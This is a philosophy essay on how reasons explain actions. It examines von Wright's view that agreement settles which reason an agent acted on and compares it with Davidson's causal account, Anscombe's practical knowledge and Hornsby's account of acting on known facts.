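If the connection exists only in the understanding, it depends on someone understanding the action. Von Wright distinguishes the agent's self-understanding from outside understanding, which is how other people understand what he did. He says that self-understanding is "somehow" basic. People normally know what they have done and why, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. Most actions never need explaining. If someone did ask, the agent would answer without hesitation and nobody would have any reason to doubt him. The "truth" of an explanation (the quotation marks are von Wright's) consists in this kind of agreement.

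Von Wright does not set out his argument for agreement in one place, but it seems to run as follows. If no independent fact connects the refusal with a reason, then neither the man's account nor his friend's can be true by matching such a fact. One of the two might instead have the final say. We usually defer to the man, which von Wright explains by saying that the man is likely to know more than anyone else about which reasons he had. Once those reasons are known, he is not necessarily the best person to say how they bear on what he did, because he may be deceiving himself or may honestly misunderstand his own action. The friend has no exclusive right to the last word either, so the remaining option is for the two of them to agree.

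If they disagree, either may persuade the other. The friend would have to use arguments, since an agreement he had just talked the man into would be worth little. He could point out that the man has turned down this family before but goes to larger parties elsewhere. He could also predict that the man will find an excuse next time. If many such predictions come true, they support the friend's explanation, although a few failures would not refute it. Von Wright says that when we call the new explanation better or truer than the old one, we mean that it matches a broader range of facts about the man's life and character.

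This is also his answer to the complaint that he has let in "boundless subjectivism". An explanation has to fit those facts, and the man and others have to be able to agree on it. If they never agree, the case remains undecided. By this von Wright means only that they have not reached a consensus, not that there is an answer nobody has found. He does allow people to count a case as decided over the objections of someone, even the agent, whose judgement they have good grounds to distrust. An obvious worry is that such a consensus could be mistaken.

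Fit and agreement are different standards, and it matters which comes first. Kietzmann takes the operative reason to be whichever one the best available interpretation picks out. On that version, the fear could have been the man's operative reason before he or anyone else agreed that it was, as long as it already gave the best account of what he did. Von Wright ties truth to the agreement itself, which people reach by appealing to fit. Kietzmann's version is easier to defend, because it does not make the truth about the refusal depend on whether a conversation took place. But it gives up some of what was shocking in von Wright's view, since how well an explanation fits the facts of a man's life does not obviously depend on anyone noticing.

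It is also not certain that von Wright took away the agent's special authority. *G. H. von Wright on Agent Self-Understanding and Action Explanation* (2017) argues that he did not, whatever he believed, because his account still gives primacy to the agent's own operative reasons. In the party example, the friend has to show that the man himself stayed away out of fear, and finding an illuminating way to look at the refusal is not enough to win the argument.

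### How von Wright came to this view

In his best-known book on the subject, *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), von Wright did not answer Davidson's question. As Raatikainen explains in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, the book offers a pattern of reasoning, the practical syllogism, as the model for explaining actions. Applied to the party, it looks like this:

The man intends to avoid a certain person.

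He considers that he cannot avoid this person unless he declines the invitation.

Therefore he sets himself to decline the invitation.

In his version of the logical connection argument, von Wright argued that we can't verify the conclusion without verifying the premises, or the premises without verifying the conclusion. But a second syllogism about avoiding a dull evening and a third about avoiding a crowd would lead to the same conclusion equally well, so the pattern can't show which of these reasons the man acted on. Von Wright saw this problem, but in a passage that Kietzmann quotes, he says the question of which set of premises we should accept for a given conclusion "will not be discussed in the present work".

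Raatikainen objects that von Wright assumed in the 1971 book that causal explanations need general laws, a view most philosophers of science have since dropped. In *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990), Rex Martin argues, against von Wright's settled opinion, that the practical syllogism is itself a causal principle, but he finds the later idea of an understanding explanation promising. If these critics are right, the 1971 book failed to rule out causes, and von Wright's later thesis cannot rely on its argument against them.

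The thesis developed over the following decade. Von Wright came to think that many actions, perhaps most, are responses to what he called challenges, such as orders, questions, traffic lights and customs, and do not fit the pattern of means and ends. The man's other engagement, which he is expected to honour, is closer to a challenge than to a goal. By the end of the 1970s, von Wright was also writing, in terms he called deliberately vague, that whether someone did a thing because of an order depends on how well this "because" fits with what else he has done, will do, and tells us about his intentions. Von Wright also changed his mind about the agent's authority. In 1971 he had written, much as Anscombe did, of a person's immediate knowledge of his own intentions, but by 1984 he held that the idea of the agent as supreme judge of his own case "withers away".

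Von Wright states the thesis in its most extreme form in the Austrian lecture. In the version that Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela published, he writes that "if we were to exaggerate", we might say that an understanding explanation is "neither true nor false". He admits that this may sound provocative and asks whether anyone could defend it.

Without the words about exaggeration, von Wright would be contradicting himself, because in the same lecture he speaks of correct explanations and says that agreement guarantees their truth. So for him reason explanations remain truth-apt in the thin sense, but he rejects truth in the thick sense. At the end of the lecture he puts this more carefully, and denies only that there is any "unqualified" truth in these matters, whether inside the agent or outside him.

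### Why there is nothing to know

According to Kietzmann, von Wright also concluded that an explanation of an action has no independent grounds of truth and therefore cannot be knowledge. Kietzmann calls this "perhaps somewhat misleading". Von Wright discussed the conclusion in a public disputation in Münster with the German philosopher Georg Meggle. The disputation first appeared in print in 1989, and again in 1994 with an afterword by von Wright, according to Meggle's *Publikationen* (2023).

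The 1984 lectures suggest how to get from the premise to the conclusion. Knowledge requires being right, and it seems that a person can be right only about what is so whether or not he thinks it is. But if nothing connected the fear with the refusal until somebody understood the refusal in light of the fear, then that understanding did not get anything right about the connection. It is a different kind of achievement, one with no object that existed beforehand.

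The weak point is the assumption that people can know only what is true independently of what they think. The members of a chess club know that they meet on Tuesdays, although only their agreement makes this so. If agreement makes an explanation true, it is hard to see why the man and his friend can't know that the explanation is true once they have agreed on it. Von Wright could answer that they would then know something about their agreement, whereas a person who says "I know why he declined" means to report something that was already the case on the day of the party. This is a fair description of what people usually mean, but it also suggests that, on his view, they are usually claiming more than they are entitled to.

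Von Wright himself writes in the Tanner Lectures that an agent normally "knows" for which reasons he acted. This is consistent with his view if "knows" means only that the agent can answer at once and that nobody has cause to doubt him. Some hold, with Anscombe, that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing helps to make it the action it is. They would deny that all knowledge has to match something independent of it, and on their view von Wright's conclusion would not follow.

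## The promise kept for a reward: whether everyone could agree on the wrong reason

In von Wright's other main example, a man promises to do something shady, perhaps criminal, for an associate, and he does it. When people ask him why, he answers that he had promised, and "a promise is a promise". But he also expected a service in return. Suppose that he did it in January. In June, after long arguments with a friend who knows him well, he admits that he did it because he was counting on the service, and not because he had promised.

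In the version that Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela published, the man has been offered a reward outright, and von Wright wonders what sort of person he is. He may be an "uncompromising moralist" who thinks people must keep every promise they make. He may be so insensitive that only the reward mattered to him. Or both reasons may have played a part. The reasons can also affect each other's strength. If the man thinks a promise to do something shady isn't binding, having made it gives him little reason to act. But the shadier the deed, the surer he can be that his associate will repay him.

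According to von Wright's basic thesis, the man made the connection between his deed and the reward in June, by coming to understand the deed as done for the reward, rather than discovering a connection that already existed. This is harder to accept here than it was for the party, because the man's first answer was so convenient for him.

### Half a lie

If the man was not lying in January, he was presumably sincere. But it is odd to call him sincere when he later takes back what he said. Von Wright concludes that he was "half sincere, half lying". The man must have expected the service at the time, or it would not have been among his reasons. Perhaps he thought of it briefly, then out of conscience put the thought aside, reminding himself that he had given his word to a friend. In this sense, von Wright says, the connection between the deed and the selfish reason was there from the beginning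 in an "embryonic" form.

This seems to take back some of von Wright's claim that there was nothing under the veil. If the embryo is only the expectation and the passing thought, it belongs to the facts of the case, and it is unclear why he calls it a connection. If it is more than that, and the expectation was already motivating the man while he avoided acknowledging it, then what he found in June had been there since January. An embryo also grows into a particular kind of animal, so if the comparison is apt, the man's state in January made some later explanations right and others wrong.

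Davidson could describe the case more simply. As Kietzmann explains, Davidson thought that people who deceive themselves have divided minds, in which conflicting beliefs and desires are kept apart. The promise would then be a reason that made sense of the deed, and the expectation of a reward, in another part of the man's mind, would be the reason that also caused it. Von Wright would probably regard these divisions as a metaphor that philosophers have turned into a theory, as he does the idea that one part of the mind represses what another part has understood.

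Von Wright could also describe the man differently, since he thinks that motives can be confused in fact and not only hard to see. Greed, shame and loyalty may have been so mixed up in January that nothing settled which of them the man acted on. But this is hard to reconcile with half-sincerity. If there was no answer in January, the man was not hiding one, even from himself, and his first account was not half a lie. Von Wright discusses the two ideas one after the other as though they supported the same conclusion, but they are better seen as descriptions of different men.

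### The patient's assent

Psychoanalysts meet a similar problem when a patient comes to accept an explanation that he at first rejected. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom von Wright succeeded as professor at Cambridge, thought that Sigmund Freud had confused reasons with causes. Freud presented himself as a scientist looking for the causes of dreams and symptoms, but he let the patient's assent help decide whether an explanation was correct. Assent would be a strange test for a cause, since we don't find out what caused a rash by asking whether the patient agrees with the diagnosis. *Through the Psychoanalytoscope*, in the London Review of Books, reports that Wittgenstein denied that explanations of motives could be causal if they rested on the person's say-so, because "a cause is found experimentally".

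Assent is a much better test for reasons. Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, attributes to Wittgenstein the view that a person's reason is whatever he sincerely gives as his reason. He has this authority because of how we use the word "reason", not because he has a better view of his own inner workings. Ben-Moshe, in *On Wittgenstein's Notion of a Surveyable Representation*, argues that Wittgenstein also entertained a more favourable reading of Freud. On this reading, Freud was arranging facts about a person's mind so that we can take them in together, much as von Wright describes the man doing in June. He was not proposing hypotheses about hidden processes. Freud may not have seen his work in either way, and *Against Wittgenstein's Reading of Freudian Psychoanalytic Methodology* (2011) argues that Wittgenstein was mistaken about what Freud wrote.

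Wittgenstein's view does not settle the case of the promise. He allows exceptions to the rule that a person's sincere answer decides what his reason was, and according to Queloz self-deception is one of them. The man has given two answers, and he did not simply lie either time. To choose between them we need something besides his word, which is why von Wright appeals to the rest of the man's life.

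Wittgenstein also saw that people may assent to an explanation for bad reasons. Benvenuto's *Wittgenstein and Psychoanalysis* (2014) quotes his remark that many people are inclined to accept Freud's explanations. Freud stressed how much people resist them, but Wittgenstein thought that if people are disinclined to accept an explanation, they are very probably also inclined to accept it. The man may confess to greed because it is a relief, and his friend may believe the confession because it is embarrassing, but neither the relief nor the embarrassment shows that he acted out of greed.

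### Acting out of character

Von Wright himself raises the objection that he has left no way to tell understanding from misunderstanding. He answers, as with the party, that a better explanation fits more of what is true about the person. The friend says that this man makes and keeps promises only when he stands to gain, and the confession in June fits that description.

But people sometimes act out of character. Suppose the man usually acts for gain, but in January he acted out of loyalty. The friend's explanation then seems to fit his life better and still be wrong. Von Wright can reply that the loyalty should show in other facts about his life. Perhaps the man turned down the service when his associate offered it, or was hurt when people assumed he wanted it. A good explanation has to take account of those facts too.

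If the loyalty never showed in anything the man did, said or felt, von Wright would have to say that there was no loyalty for anyone to be mistaken about. Davidson could say that it caused the deed and left no other trace. Neither answer is obviously right, but nobody will ever have to decide such a case. When there is some evidence of what moved the man, von Wright can distinguish better explanations from worse ones.

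### Agreement under pressure

A harder objection is that a brainwashed man and the people who brainwashed him could agree on the wrong reason for what he did. Suppose the police keep the man awake for several nights until he says, and believes, that he kept his promise for the reward. He and the police now agree, but he may have kept it for another reason.

Von Wright does not accept an agreement of this kind. He says a brainwashed man's testimony is worth little, because the authority has passed to whoever brainwashed him. The friend must use arguments instead, but von Wright admits that there is no sharp line between arguing with someone and brainwashing him.

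Von Wright also needs to explain why, if agreement makes an explanation true, an agreement produced by exhaustion is any worse than one produced by argument. The obvious answer is that the police would have got the same confession whatever the man's life had been like. Von Wright can give this answer, but then agreement counts only when it depends on the facts, so fit with the facts, more than agreement, seems to make the explanation true.

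Honest people can also agree on the wrong reason. Suppose the man and his friend have argued fairly and agreed that he acted from greed. His sister then finds a letter he wrote to her the night before he kept his promise, saying he hopes his associate won't offer him a reward because he would be ashamed to take it. The letter might well change both their minds. So everyone can agree on an explanation they would give up if they knew more.

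Von Wright has to deny the stronger claim that people who all agree could still be wrong when there was nothing left to learn. On this interpretation, the truth of a reason explanation would resemble Crispin Wright's superassertibility, since the explanation would have to survive anything more that people could learn. Von Wright does not put it this way. In the summary printed with the Austrian lecture, he calls consensus the "criterion of truth" and adds that people may be unable to reach it even "in principle". If they sometimes can't, some questions about why a person acted have no answer.

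Von Wright also thought his view offered some protection against brainwashing. He was speaking in 1984, which he called an "ominous year". He observed that people who override what others say about their own motives often appeal to a "higher" truth, perhaps one backed by science. Those who resist them tend to appeal to an "inner" truth that only they can see. Von Wright wanted to stop both sides from relying on such truths.

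However, the man in the police cell might want to say that the police are wrong about why he did it, and would still be wrong if they brainwashed him into agreeing. Von Wright allows him only the weaker claim that their explanation fits his life badly. That may be enough if his life supports his own account. But even if von Wright's view did make brainwashing harder to justify, that would not show that the view was correct.

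### What the friend's predictions track

The friend predicts that the man will let the next person down unless he has something to gain. If such predictions keep coming true, it is natural to think that the friend has identified something real that was already there in January, before anyone agreed about it.

Von Wright can accept this about the man's character, since he never doubted that there are facts about character. But a character is a pattern over many occasions and does not settle every one of them, so the friend may be wrong about January even if he is right about how the man usually behaves.

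The content of the prediction is more of a problem, because the friend is saying that whether the man keeps a promise depends on whether he expects to gain by it. Von Wright similarly asks, when he introduces the example, whether the man would have kept his promise if he had not expected a service. Both the claim and the question seem to be about what makes a difference to what, and many philosophers would call them causal.

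Von Wright perhaps ought to call them causal too, given his own account of causation. In *Explanation and Understanding* he had suggested, roughly, that one thing causes another if we could bring about or prevent the second by bringing about or preventing the first. *Teon teoria ja historiallinen selittäminen* (2011), a Finnish essay on that book, argues that this idea is on the right track and doesn't rule out causal explanations of actions. For instance, before the man's next promise falls due, the friend could tell him that the person he promised is about to emigrate and will never be able to reward him. If the man then breaks the promise, that is some evidence that his conduct depended on the expected reward. Von Wright himself says that we can influence what people do by correcting their beliefs about how to get what they want.

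He could answer that the friend has only changed which reasons the man has, and that this does not show which of them he acted on in January. Nobody can repeat January to find out, but when people want to know someone's real reason, they often ask what he would have done without it. So it is hard to maintain that people have no interest in causes.

### January and June

It also seems odd that a conversation in June could settle what moved a man in January. Von Wright would reply that the facts of January do not change. The man had promised, he expected a service, and he did the deed. In June he only sees these facts in a new arrangement.

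Some descriptions of the past do depend on what happens later. The war that began in 1914 became the First World War because a second began in 1939, not because people came to see 1914 differently. Nothing comparable happened between January and June; the man only changed his mind.

Wittgenstein suggests another reply in a remark that Queloz quotes. He says that a truthful confession is important because of the special consequences people can draw from it, not because it renders some process correctly. After the man's confession, for example, his friend knows better how far to trust him, and the two of them can talk about what he did in a way they could not before. This explains much of why confessions matter to people. But the friend also asked a question about January, and he will probably take the confession as an answer to it.

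The objection is strongest if truth consists in the agreement itself. Suppose that in March the man's sister said he had done it for the reward. If agreement made this true in June, it was not true when she said it, although nothing she was talking about has changed since. If truth consists in the best fit, she may have been right in March. But Kietzmann appeals to the best available interpretation, which avoids the objection only if "available" does not mean available to someone at the time, because the best interpretation anyone has thought of can also change between March and June.

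### Are causes superfluous?

Kietzmann defends von Wright mainly by arguing that we don't need causes when we look for a coherent, true story that the person can accept. Sometimes the person rejects the story that fits best, as the man did before he confessed, but we do not settle such a conflict by looking for a cause. Kietzmann compares the causal claim to Wittgenstein's image of a wheel that turns without moving anything else and so is not part of the mechanism.

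He adds that Davidson's own theory of interpretation does not use this wheel either. Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter", who has to work out what a stranger means, believes and wants without knowing any of it in advance. This is hard because each depends on the others. If the stranger says "I owe it to him", the stranger may believe that he has a duty, or he may use "owe" only of business debts and want to be rid of one. We can change our view of what he means if we also change our view of what he believes and wants.

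To break into this circle, the interpreter starts from evidence about which sentences the stranger would prefer to be true. He then looks for a theory that assigns meanings, beliefs and desires all at once. Davidson built the theory from a logical account of truth and a mathematical account of how people choose when they are uncertain. The interpreter must also follow what Davidson called the principle of charity, which is to assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world and mostly rational, by the interpreter's own standards. The best theory is the one that makes the most sense of the stranger overall, though Davidson accepted that the evidence might not single out one theory.

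To show what belief, desire and meaning are, Davidson described how an interpreter could in principle come to understand another person. He did not think that real people go through these steps. Even so, Kietzmann points out that the interpreter never asks which desire caused an action. He quotes Geert Keil's complaint that Davidson seems to follow a rule of thumb, "best reason = strongest cause". The interpreter finds the reason that best explains the action and only afterwards calls it the cause.

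This is a good point against Davidson, but it may prove less than Kietzmann wants. Causes do have a place in Davidson's theory, because the interpreter works out what some of the stranger's sentences are about by noticing what causes him to accept them. More importantly, radical interpretation is mostly a way of finding out what people believe and want. An interpreter could conclude that the man wanted both to keep his word and to get the reward, and still not know which desire he acted on. If the theory does not answer Davidson's question, it is not surprising that the answer he gave elsewhere plays no part in it.

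### Finding out and making true

A more general reply to Kietzmann is that something can make a claim true even if we don't rely on it to find out that the claim is true. Doctors diagnosed measles from the rash and the fever long before anyone knew about viruses, but their correct diagnoses were correct because the patients had the virus.

Queloz discusses a fallacy that shows what may have gone wrong. If a woman knows who her father is but can only guess who a masked man is, it doesn't follow that the masked man is not her father. Similarly, we identify a person's reason by its fit with his life, and we don't identify causes that way, but it doesn't follow that his reason was not a cause.

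Von Wright could resist the comparison with measles, because he distinguishes symptoms from criteria, as Wittgenstein did. A rash is a symptom of measles because we can establish in another way whether the patient has the disease. What people say and do is our criterion for the reasons they have, because nothing further would settle the matter with certainty. Von Wright says that having a reason is a "global" fact about a person, which we can't pin down to a state or process at a particular time and place.

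If von Wright is right, Kietzmann does not commit the fallacy, because he is arguing from what we mean when we talk about reasons, not from how we happen to find out about them. However, von Wright draws this distinction for the reasons a person has, and it is less plausible for the reason the person acted on. When the friend asks whether the man really did it for the reward, he seems to allow for an answer that he could not recognise from everything he knows about the man. Perhaps he is misled by a false picture, as von Wright believed, but showing this would take more than describing how people answer the question.

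### Nerves as truth-makers

The most obvious place to look for such an answer is the man's nervous system, but von Wright denies that the causes found there could be what makes the reason explanation true. He agrees that the man's muscles moved because of signals from his brain. The man's upbringing had "programmed" his nervous system to respond in certain ways, so it is no coincidence that his body moves when he has reason to move it. Von Wright even says that there is only one chain of events here as far as physical reality is concerned.

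Kietzmann argues that nerve signals and reasons explain different things. Suppose the shady deed was forging a signature. The signals explain why the man's hand moved across the paper, while his reasons explain why he forged the signature. As with the key in the lock, the same movement could have belonged to a different action, such as practising his handwriting. Kietzmann concludes that we need not regard the action and the movement as one event.

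This does not refute Davidson, who held that one event can have two descriptions even if we cannot derive either from the other. Von Wright seems to come close to agreeing with Davidson when he says that there is only one chain of events.

Von Wright also has an example that looks more threatening to Davidson. Someone secretly gives a man an injection that will make his arm rise two minutes later. Just as it takes effect, the man reaches up for a book. Von Wright says that the man acted for his own reason, although his arm would have risen anyway. If this is correct, a reason explanation can be true when something else was enough to cause the movement. But the man's intention might also have been enough to raise his arm, in which case the movement had two causes and the example is no objection to Davidson. If the injection alone raised the arm, it is doubtful that the man reached for the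 book, rather than merely intending to while his arm rose. Von Wright admits that the case is artificial.

His best argument is still about the order in which we learn these things. Suppose scientists find two patterns of activity in the brain of the man who kept his promise, and that one of them set off the movement of his hand. They can learn which pattern goes with expecting a reward and which with a sense of obligation only by studying people whose reasons they already understand. So the nerve signals, described simply as nerve signals, do not make it true that he kept his promise for the reward. But once the scientists have matched the patterns with the reasons, it might still be a fact about the man's nerves that one reason led him to act and the other did not.

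Von Wright is more cautious about this possibility than his thesis requires. He imagines a "lie detector" that measures changes in blood pressure or adrenaline. If a man denies having acted out of fear, the measurements can support our suspicion that he did. If he was not aware of any fear, von Wright thinks it may be wisest to suspend judgement, though the result might lead the man to notice something he really had been afraid of. This advice is sensible, but we would also expect it from someone who thought there was a fact about the man's motive that the measurements had not settled.

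### Another account of truth

Whether von Wright denies that reason explanations are true depends on which part of his view we take to be basic. If agreement makes them true, he keeps the word "true" but applies it to agreement, which people can reach through exhaustion or because a confession is pleasing. He tries to rule out such cases, but he can do so only by appealing to the facts of the person's life.

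If fit with those facts is basic, he is offering another account of truth, on which an explanation is true in much the way that a drawing is a good likeness. A good likeness depends on the face and on what people count as a likeness. The drawing can be a good likeness before anyone has compared it with the face, and everyone who looks at it in poor light may get it wrong. But no hidden fact, beyond how the drawing and the face look, could make it a bad likeness. Similarly, the man could have acted for the reward in January even though he and everyone else believed that he was keeping his word.

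This is more than truth in the thin sense, because the explanation can be true without anyone having understood the action, but less than Davidson wanted, because what counts as a good fit still depends on what makes sense to people. It also allows that sometimes no explanation fits best. If the man's motives in January were as confused as von Wright thinks motives sometimes are, it was not true then that he acted for the reward rather than for the promise, and his confession does not change that. He has decided how to regard what he did, which may affect how he treats his next promise.

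## The man at the pump and the skater on thin ice: knowledge as the connection

The man who did the shady favour settled on his final account of it in June, five months after he did it. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe was more interested in what people can say about an action while they are still doing it. In *Intention* (1957), she imagines a man pumping poisoned water into a house. As Kietzmann interprets her, the man's operative reason is the one he knows, without observation, to be his reason.

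Other philosophers, among them Jennifer Hornsby and John Hyman, connect reasons with a different kind of knowledge, knowledge about the world. They ask, for example, whether a skater must know that the ice is thin in order to stay off it because it is thin. The two proposals are independent, since a skater can know why he is keeping to the edge of a pond but be wrong about the ice, or know about the ice but deceive himself about why he is keeping to the edge.

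### One action, several answers

In Anscombe's story, someone has contaminated the water at its source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they can't be cured. The leaders of a murderous regime live in the house with their families. The poisoner has worked out that better people will come to power if the leaders die, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

If we ask the man at the pump why he is moving his arm up and down, he can answer that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping water, he can say that he is filling the tank that supplies the house, and if we ask why he is doing that, he can say that he is poisoning the people who live there. These are four descriptions of the same action, and as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, the questions reveal an order among them, in which each description takes in more of what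 he is bringing about. If we then ask why he is poisoning these people and he says that better people will then govern, he is stating the further intention with which he acts, not describing something that is happening now.

Many other descriptions of the action are true but have no place in this order. The man's arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. In a passage included in God and the Good Life's teaching essay *Anscombe's Intention*, someone asks him why he is tapping out that rhythm, and he replies that he didn't realize he was. With this reply he rejects the question, and his action is not intentional under that description. Davidson could agree, since he said much the same about the man who unknowingly warned a prowler by turning on a light.

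"Why?" also has a sense that Anscombe wants to set aside. A person who has knocked a cup off a table may explain that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. This explanation gives the cause of the accident, but not a reason for acting. By contrast, "He killed my father" does give a reason for killing someone. Both answers mention something that happened beforehand, so we can't separate reasons from causes by whether they refer to the past or the future.

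Anscombe also considers a man who knows that the water will poison the household but says he didn't care. Suppose he is pumping only because it is his job. He knows that he is poisoning people, and he may even think that the country would be better off without them, but neither is his reason for pumping. So he has to know how the true descriptions of his action are connected as means and ends, not just that they are true. He knows that he is moving his arm in order to pump, and pumping in order to earn his wages.

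Kietzmann uses this kind of knowledge to answer Davidson's challenge. Only an operative reason, not a merely candidate one, is part of what the agent knows in this way about her own action. The man at the gym, for instance, knows that he is there to get away from his brother-in-law. He also knows that exercise would help him lose weight, but he does not know himself to be exercising for that purpose.

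### Knowing without looking

Anscombe calls the agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, and why, practical knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action gives the example of a teacher who, unlike anyone else, knows what she is writing on a board without looking at it. People also know where their arms and legs are without looking, so something else must distinguish practical knowledge.

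Anscombe describes this feature with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, knowledge that is "the cause of what it understands". A pupil's knowledge of what is on the board comes from the board, but the teacher's knowledge of what she is writing helps to determine what she is doing.

Kietzmann takes Anscombe to mean by "cause" what followers of Aristotle call a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The word is misleading here because Anscombe does not mean, or at least does not mainly mean, that a thought in the teacher's head sets her hand moving. What the man at the pump knows about his action makes it an act of poisoning and not, say, a way of keeping warm. Philosophers still dispute whether practical knowledge is also a cause in the ordinary sense. If it is, Anscombe's view is closer to Davidson's than she would have liked, since she argued against the idea that explanations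 of action are causal.

The difference in direction shows when something goes wrong. If the teacher means to write "Tuesday" and writes "Thursday", a pupil who reads it as "Tuesday" should change his mind, but the teacher should change what is on the board. Anscombe says the teacher's mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement. Practical knowledge also has its own kind of contradiction. If someone says she is going to bed at midnight, a friend who answers that she never keeps such resolutions gives evidence against what she said. According to Anscombe, the friend would contradict her only by saying something like "You won't, for I am going to stop you."

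This account may explain how people can say why they are acting without consulting evidence, a problem that Davidson left open. If the agent's knowledge helps to make her action what it is, she doesn't need to investigate the action to find out what it is. But a thought can help make itself true without being knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who trips partly because he thinks he is going to trip, and another who completes a difficult jump partly through wishful thinking. Both thoughts come true, but neither person knew what would happen.

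Defenders of practical knowledge therefore have to say what the teacher has that these people lack. One answer is that she is right about what she is writing because she has the skill of writing, whereas the jumper was lucky. This seems plausible as an account of how she knows what she is doing, but less plausible as an account of how she knows why, because her skill at writing does nothing to ensure that she is right about her motives.

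If Anscombe is right, a reason explanation can be simply false. Someone who says that the man is pumping only for his wages is wrong if the man knows that he is pumping in order to kill the leaders. The fact that makes this explanation false already holds while he pumps, so it does not depend on a later conversation, as it seemed to in von Wright's example of the promise. But it does depend on the man's own understanding of what he is doing. His own explanation would therefore be true in more than the thin sense, but not in Davidson's thick sense.

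### Ten carbon copies

Davidson thought that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. He imagines a man pressing hard as he writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, hoping to make ten legible copies at once. The man does not know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, but Davidson says that if he is making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Kietzmann reports that this example led most analytic philosophers to abandon the notion of practical knowledge for a while.

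The American philosopher Michael Thompson has replied that practical knowledge is about actions in progress. A woman can be crossing a street even if she never reaches the other side, and she can be writing a letter while she is in the kitchen making a snack. Similarly, the man can be making ten copies when only five have come out, provided he can go back and make the rest. In that case, he may well know that he is making ten copies, even though he doesn't know that he will succeed on the first try.

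Thompson's reply does not work if the man has only one attempt, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a copy-making tournament. Some of Anscombe's defenders accept that he would then not know that he was making ten copies, but say that he would not be making them intentionally either, because his success would depend too much on luck. Kietzmann adds that such cases are marginal, and that a theory of action should start from the central ones. But a claim about all intentional action has to be true of the marginal cases too, even if his advice is reasonable for building a theory.

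John Schwenkler gives a better counterexample, again using the man at the pump. Suppose the man has several cisterns to fill and knows that some are broken, but not which. He is filling a sound one in order to poison the household. His success is not luck, since he controls what he is doing at every stage, and it makes sense to ask him why he is filling the cistern. But he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. He would have thought the same at a broken one, so he doesn't know. Shepherd and Carter also reject the knowledge requirement, and their case too involves an agent with more control than Davidson's copier.

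Davidson required only that a person know what he is doing under at least one description that makes it intentional. The copier, for example, knows that he is writing, even if he doesn't know how many copies he is making.

These examples weaken the proposal about reasons less than they weaken the claim that people always know what they are doing. The copier can know that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies without knowing whether he is making them. The man at the cisterns knows what he is moving the handle for. This knowledge of one's purpose may be enough to distinguish operative reasons from merely candidate ones.

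But if practical knowledge is only knowledge of one's purposes, Anscombe's view loses much of its interest. She claimed that a person can know events in the outside world, such as water going into a tank, in the immediate way that people are usually thought to know only their own minds. Davidson could easily have accepted that people usually know what they are trying to achieve.

### The donor who wanted to look generous

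People do not always know their purposes either. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He thinks he is doing it to help her. In fact he is doing it to appear generous, to himself as well as to others, but he can't admit this to himself. Kietzmann concludes that the reason Adrian "knows" practically is not the reason for which he acts.

Kietzmann puts "knows" in quotation marks because nobody can know what is false. Anscombe's defenders could therefore reply that Adrian has no practical knowledge of why he is giving the money, so the proposal does not wrongly identify his reason as helping Betty. But then it identifies no reason, and Adrian does have one. If the defenders say instead that his reason is whatever he sincerely takes it to be, the proposal identifies the wrong one. Anscombe would not have said that, because she thought it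 absurd that the man at the pump could settle what he intended by telling himself that he only meant to earn his living.

Perhaps Adrian does know why he is giving the money but can't put it into words. Suppose he waits until their friends are in the room before he hands Betty the cheque, and makes it larger when one of them looks over. It would be natural to say that at some level he knows what he is after. *What we know when we act* offers some support for this idea, since it argues that cases in which people act absent-mindedly, or can't say what they are doing, are a problem only for versions of Anscombe's view on which an agent must be able to state what she knows.

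Adrian, however, would sincerely deny having this knowledge. We would credit him with it only because of how he times the gift and adjusts the amount. But this behaviour supports Davidson's account just as well, since Davidson could say that a desire for admiration causes it. We have no separate evidence that Adrian's knowledge, and not just his desire, connects his reason with the gift.

Kietzmann's own solution combines Anscombe with von Wright, who preferred to speak of understanding here, so that how well a reason fits the rest of Adrian's life can overrule what he says about the gift. This gives the right answer about Adrian, but if fit with his life makes the desire for admiration his operative reason, then his knowledge does not. Either different things make reasons operative in different people, or fit does so in everyone and most people happen to know which of their reasons fits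 best. The second option seems simpler. It implies that people normally have practical knowledge when they act for a reason, but that this knowledge does not make the reason operative.

### The skater at the edge

*A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons* (Hornsby, 2007) is about the facts that people act on. In one example, Edna skates at the edge of a pond because the ice in the middle is thin. This explanation might seem to be true as long as Edna keeps to the edge because she believes that the ice is thin, and the thinness of the ice is in fact a reason for her to do so.

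Hornsby's other skater, Edmund, meets both conditions. He keeps to the edge because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is dangerously thin. The friend is normally reliable, but on this occasion he simply wanted Edmund to stay out of the middle and had no view about the ice at all. As it happens, the ice is thin. Hornsby thinks that one of these explanations is true and the other false:

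Edmund kept to the edge because he believed that the ice was thin.

Edmund kept to the edge because the ice was thin.

The second explanation seems false because the state of the ice had nothing to do with what Edmund did. The friend would have told him the same thing if the ice had been a foot thick, and Edmund would have skated along the same line. His belief that the ice is thin is true, and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it. Hornsby concludes that people can act for the reason that something is so only if they know that it is so.

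Whether the thin ice is Edmund's reason therefore depends on what we mean by "reason". Hornsby allows that he has a reason in the sense we need to understand someone's behaviour. As with the gardener who waits until dusk, this reason is what he believes, not his believing it. Sometimes the believing is the reason, as when a man goes to a doctor because he believes that someone is constantly following him, and the belief may be a symptom of paranoia. But although Edmund acts on the belief that the ice is thin, the fact that it is thin is not a reason on which he acts.

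Hornsby sums this up by saying that someone who acts because she believes something either acts because she knows it, and so also because it is so, or acts because she merely believes it. Her example is a girl, Maja, who is looking for a lost pet rabbit. In one version Maja sees a rabbit and runs towards it, and in another she hallucinates a rabbit and runs in the same direction. She runs in both versions because she believes that a rabbit is there. In the first version alone, we can also say that she runs because a rabbit is there, which means that she is responding to something outside her.

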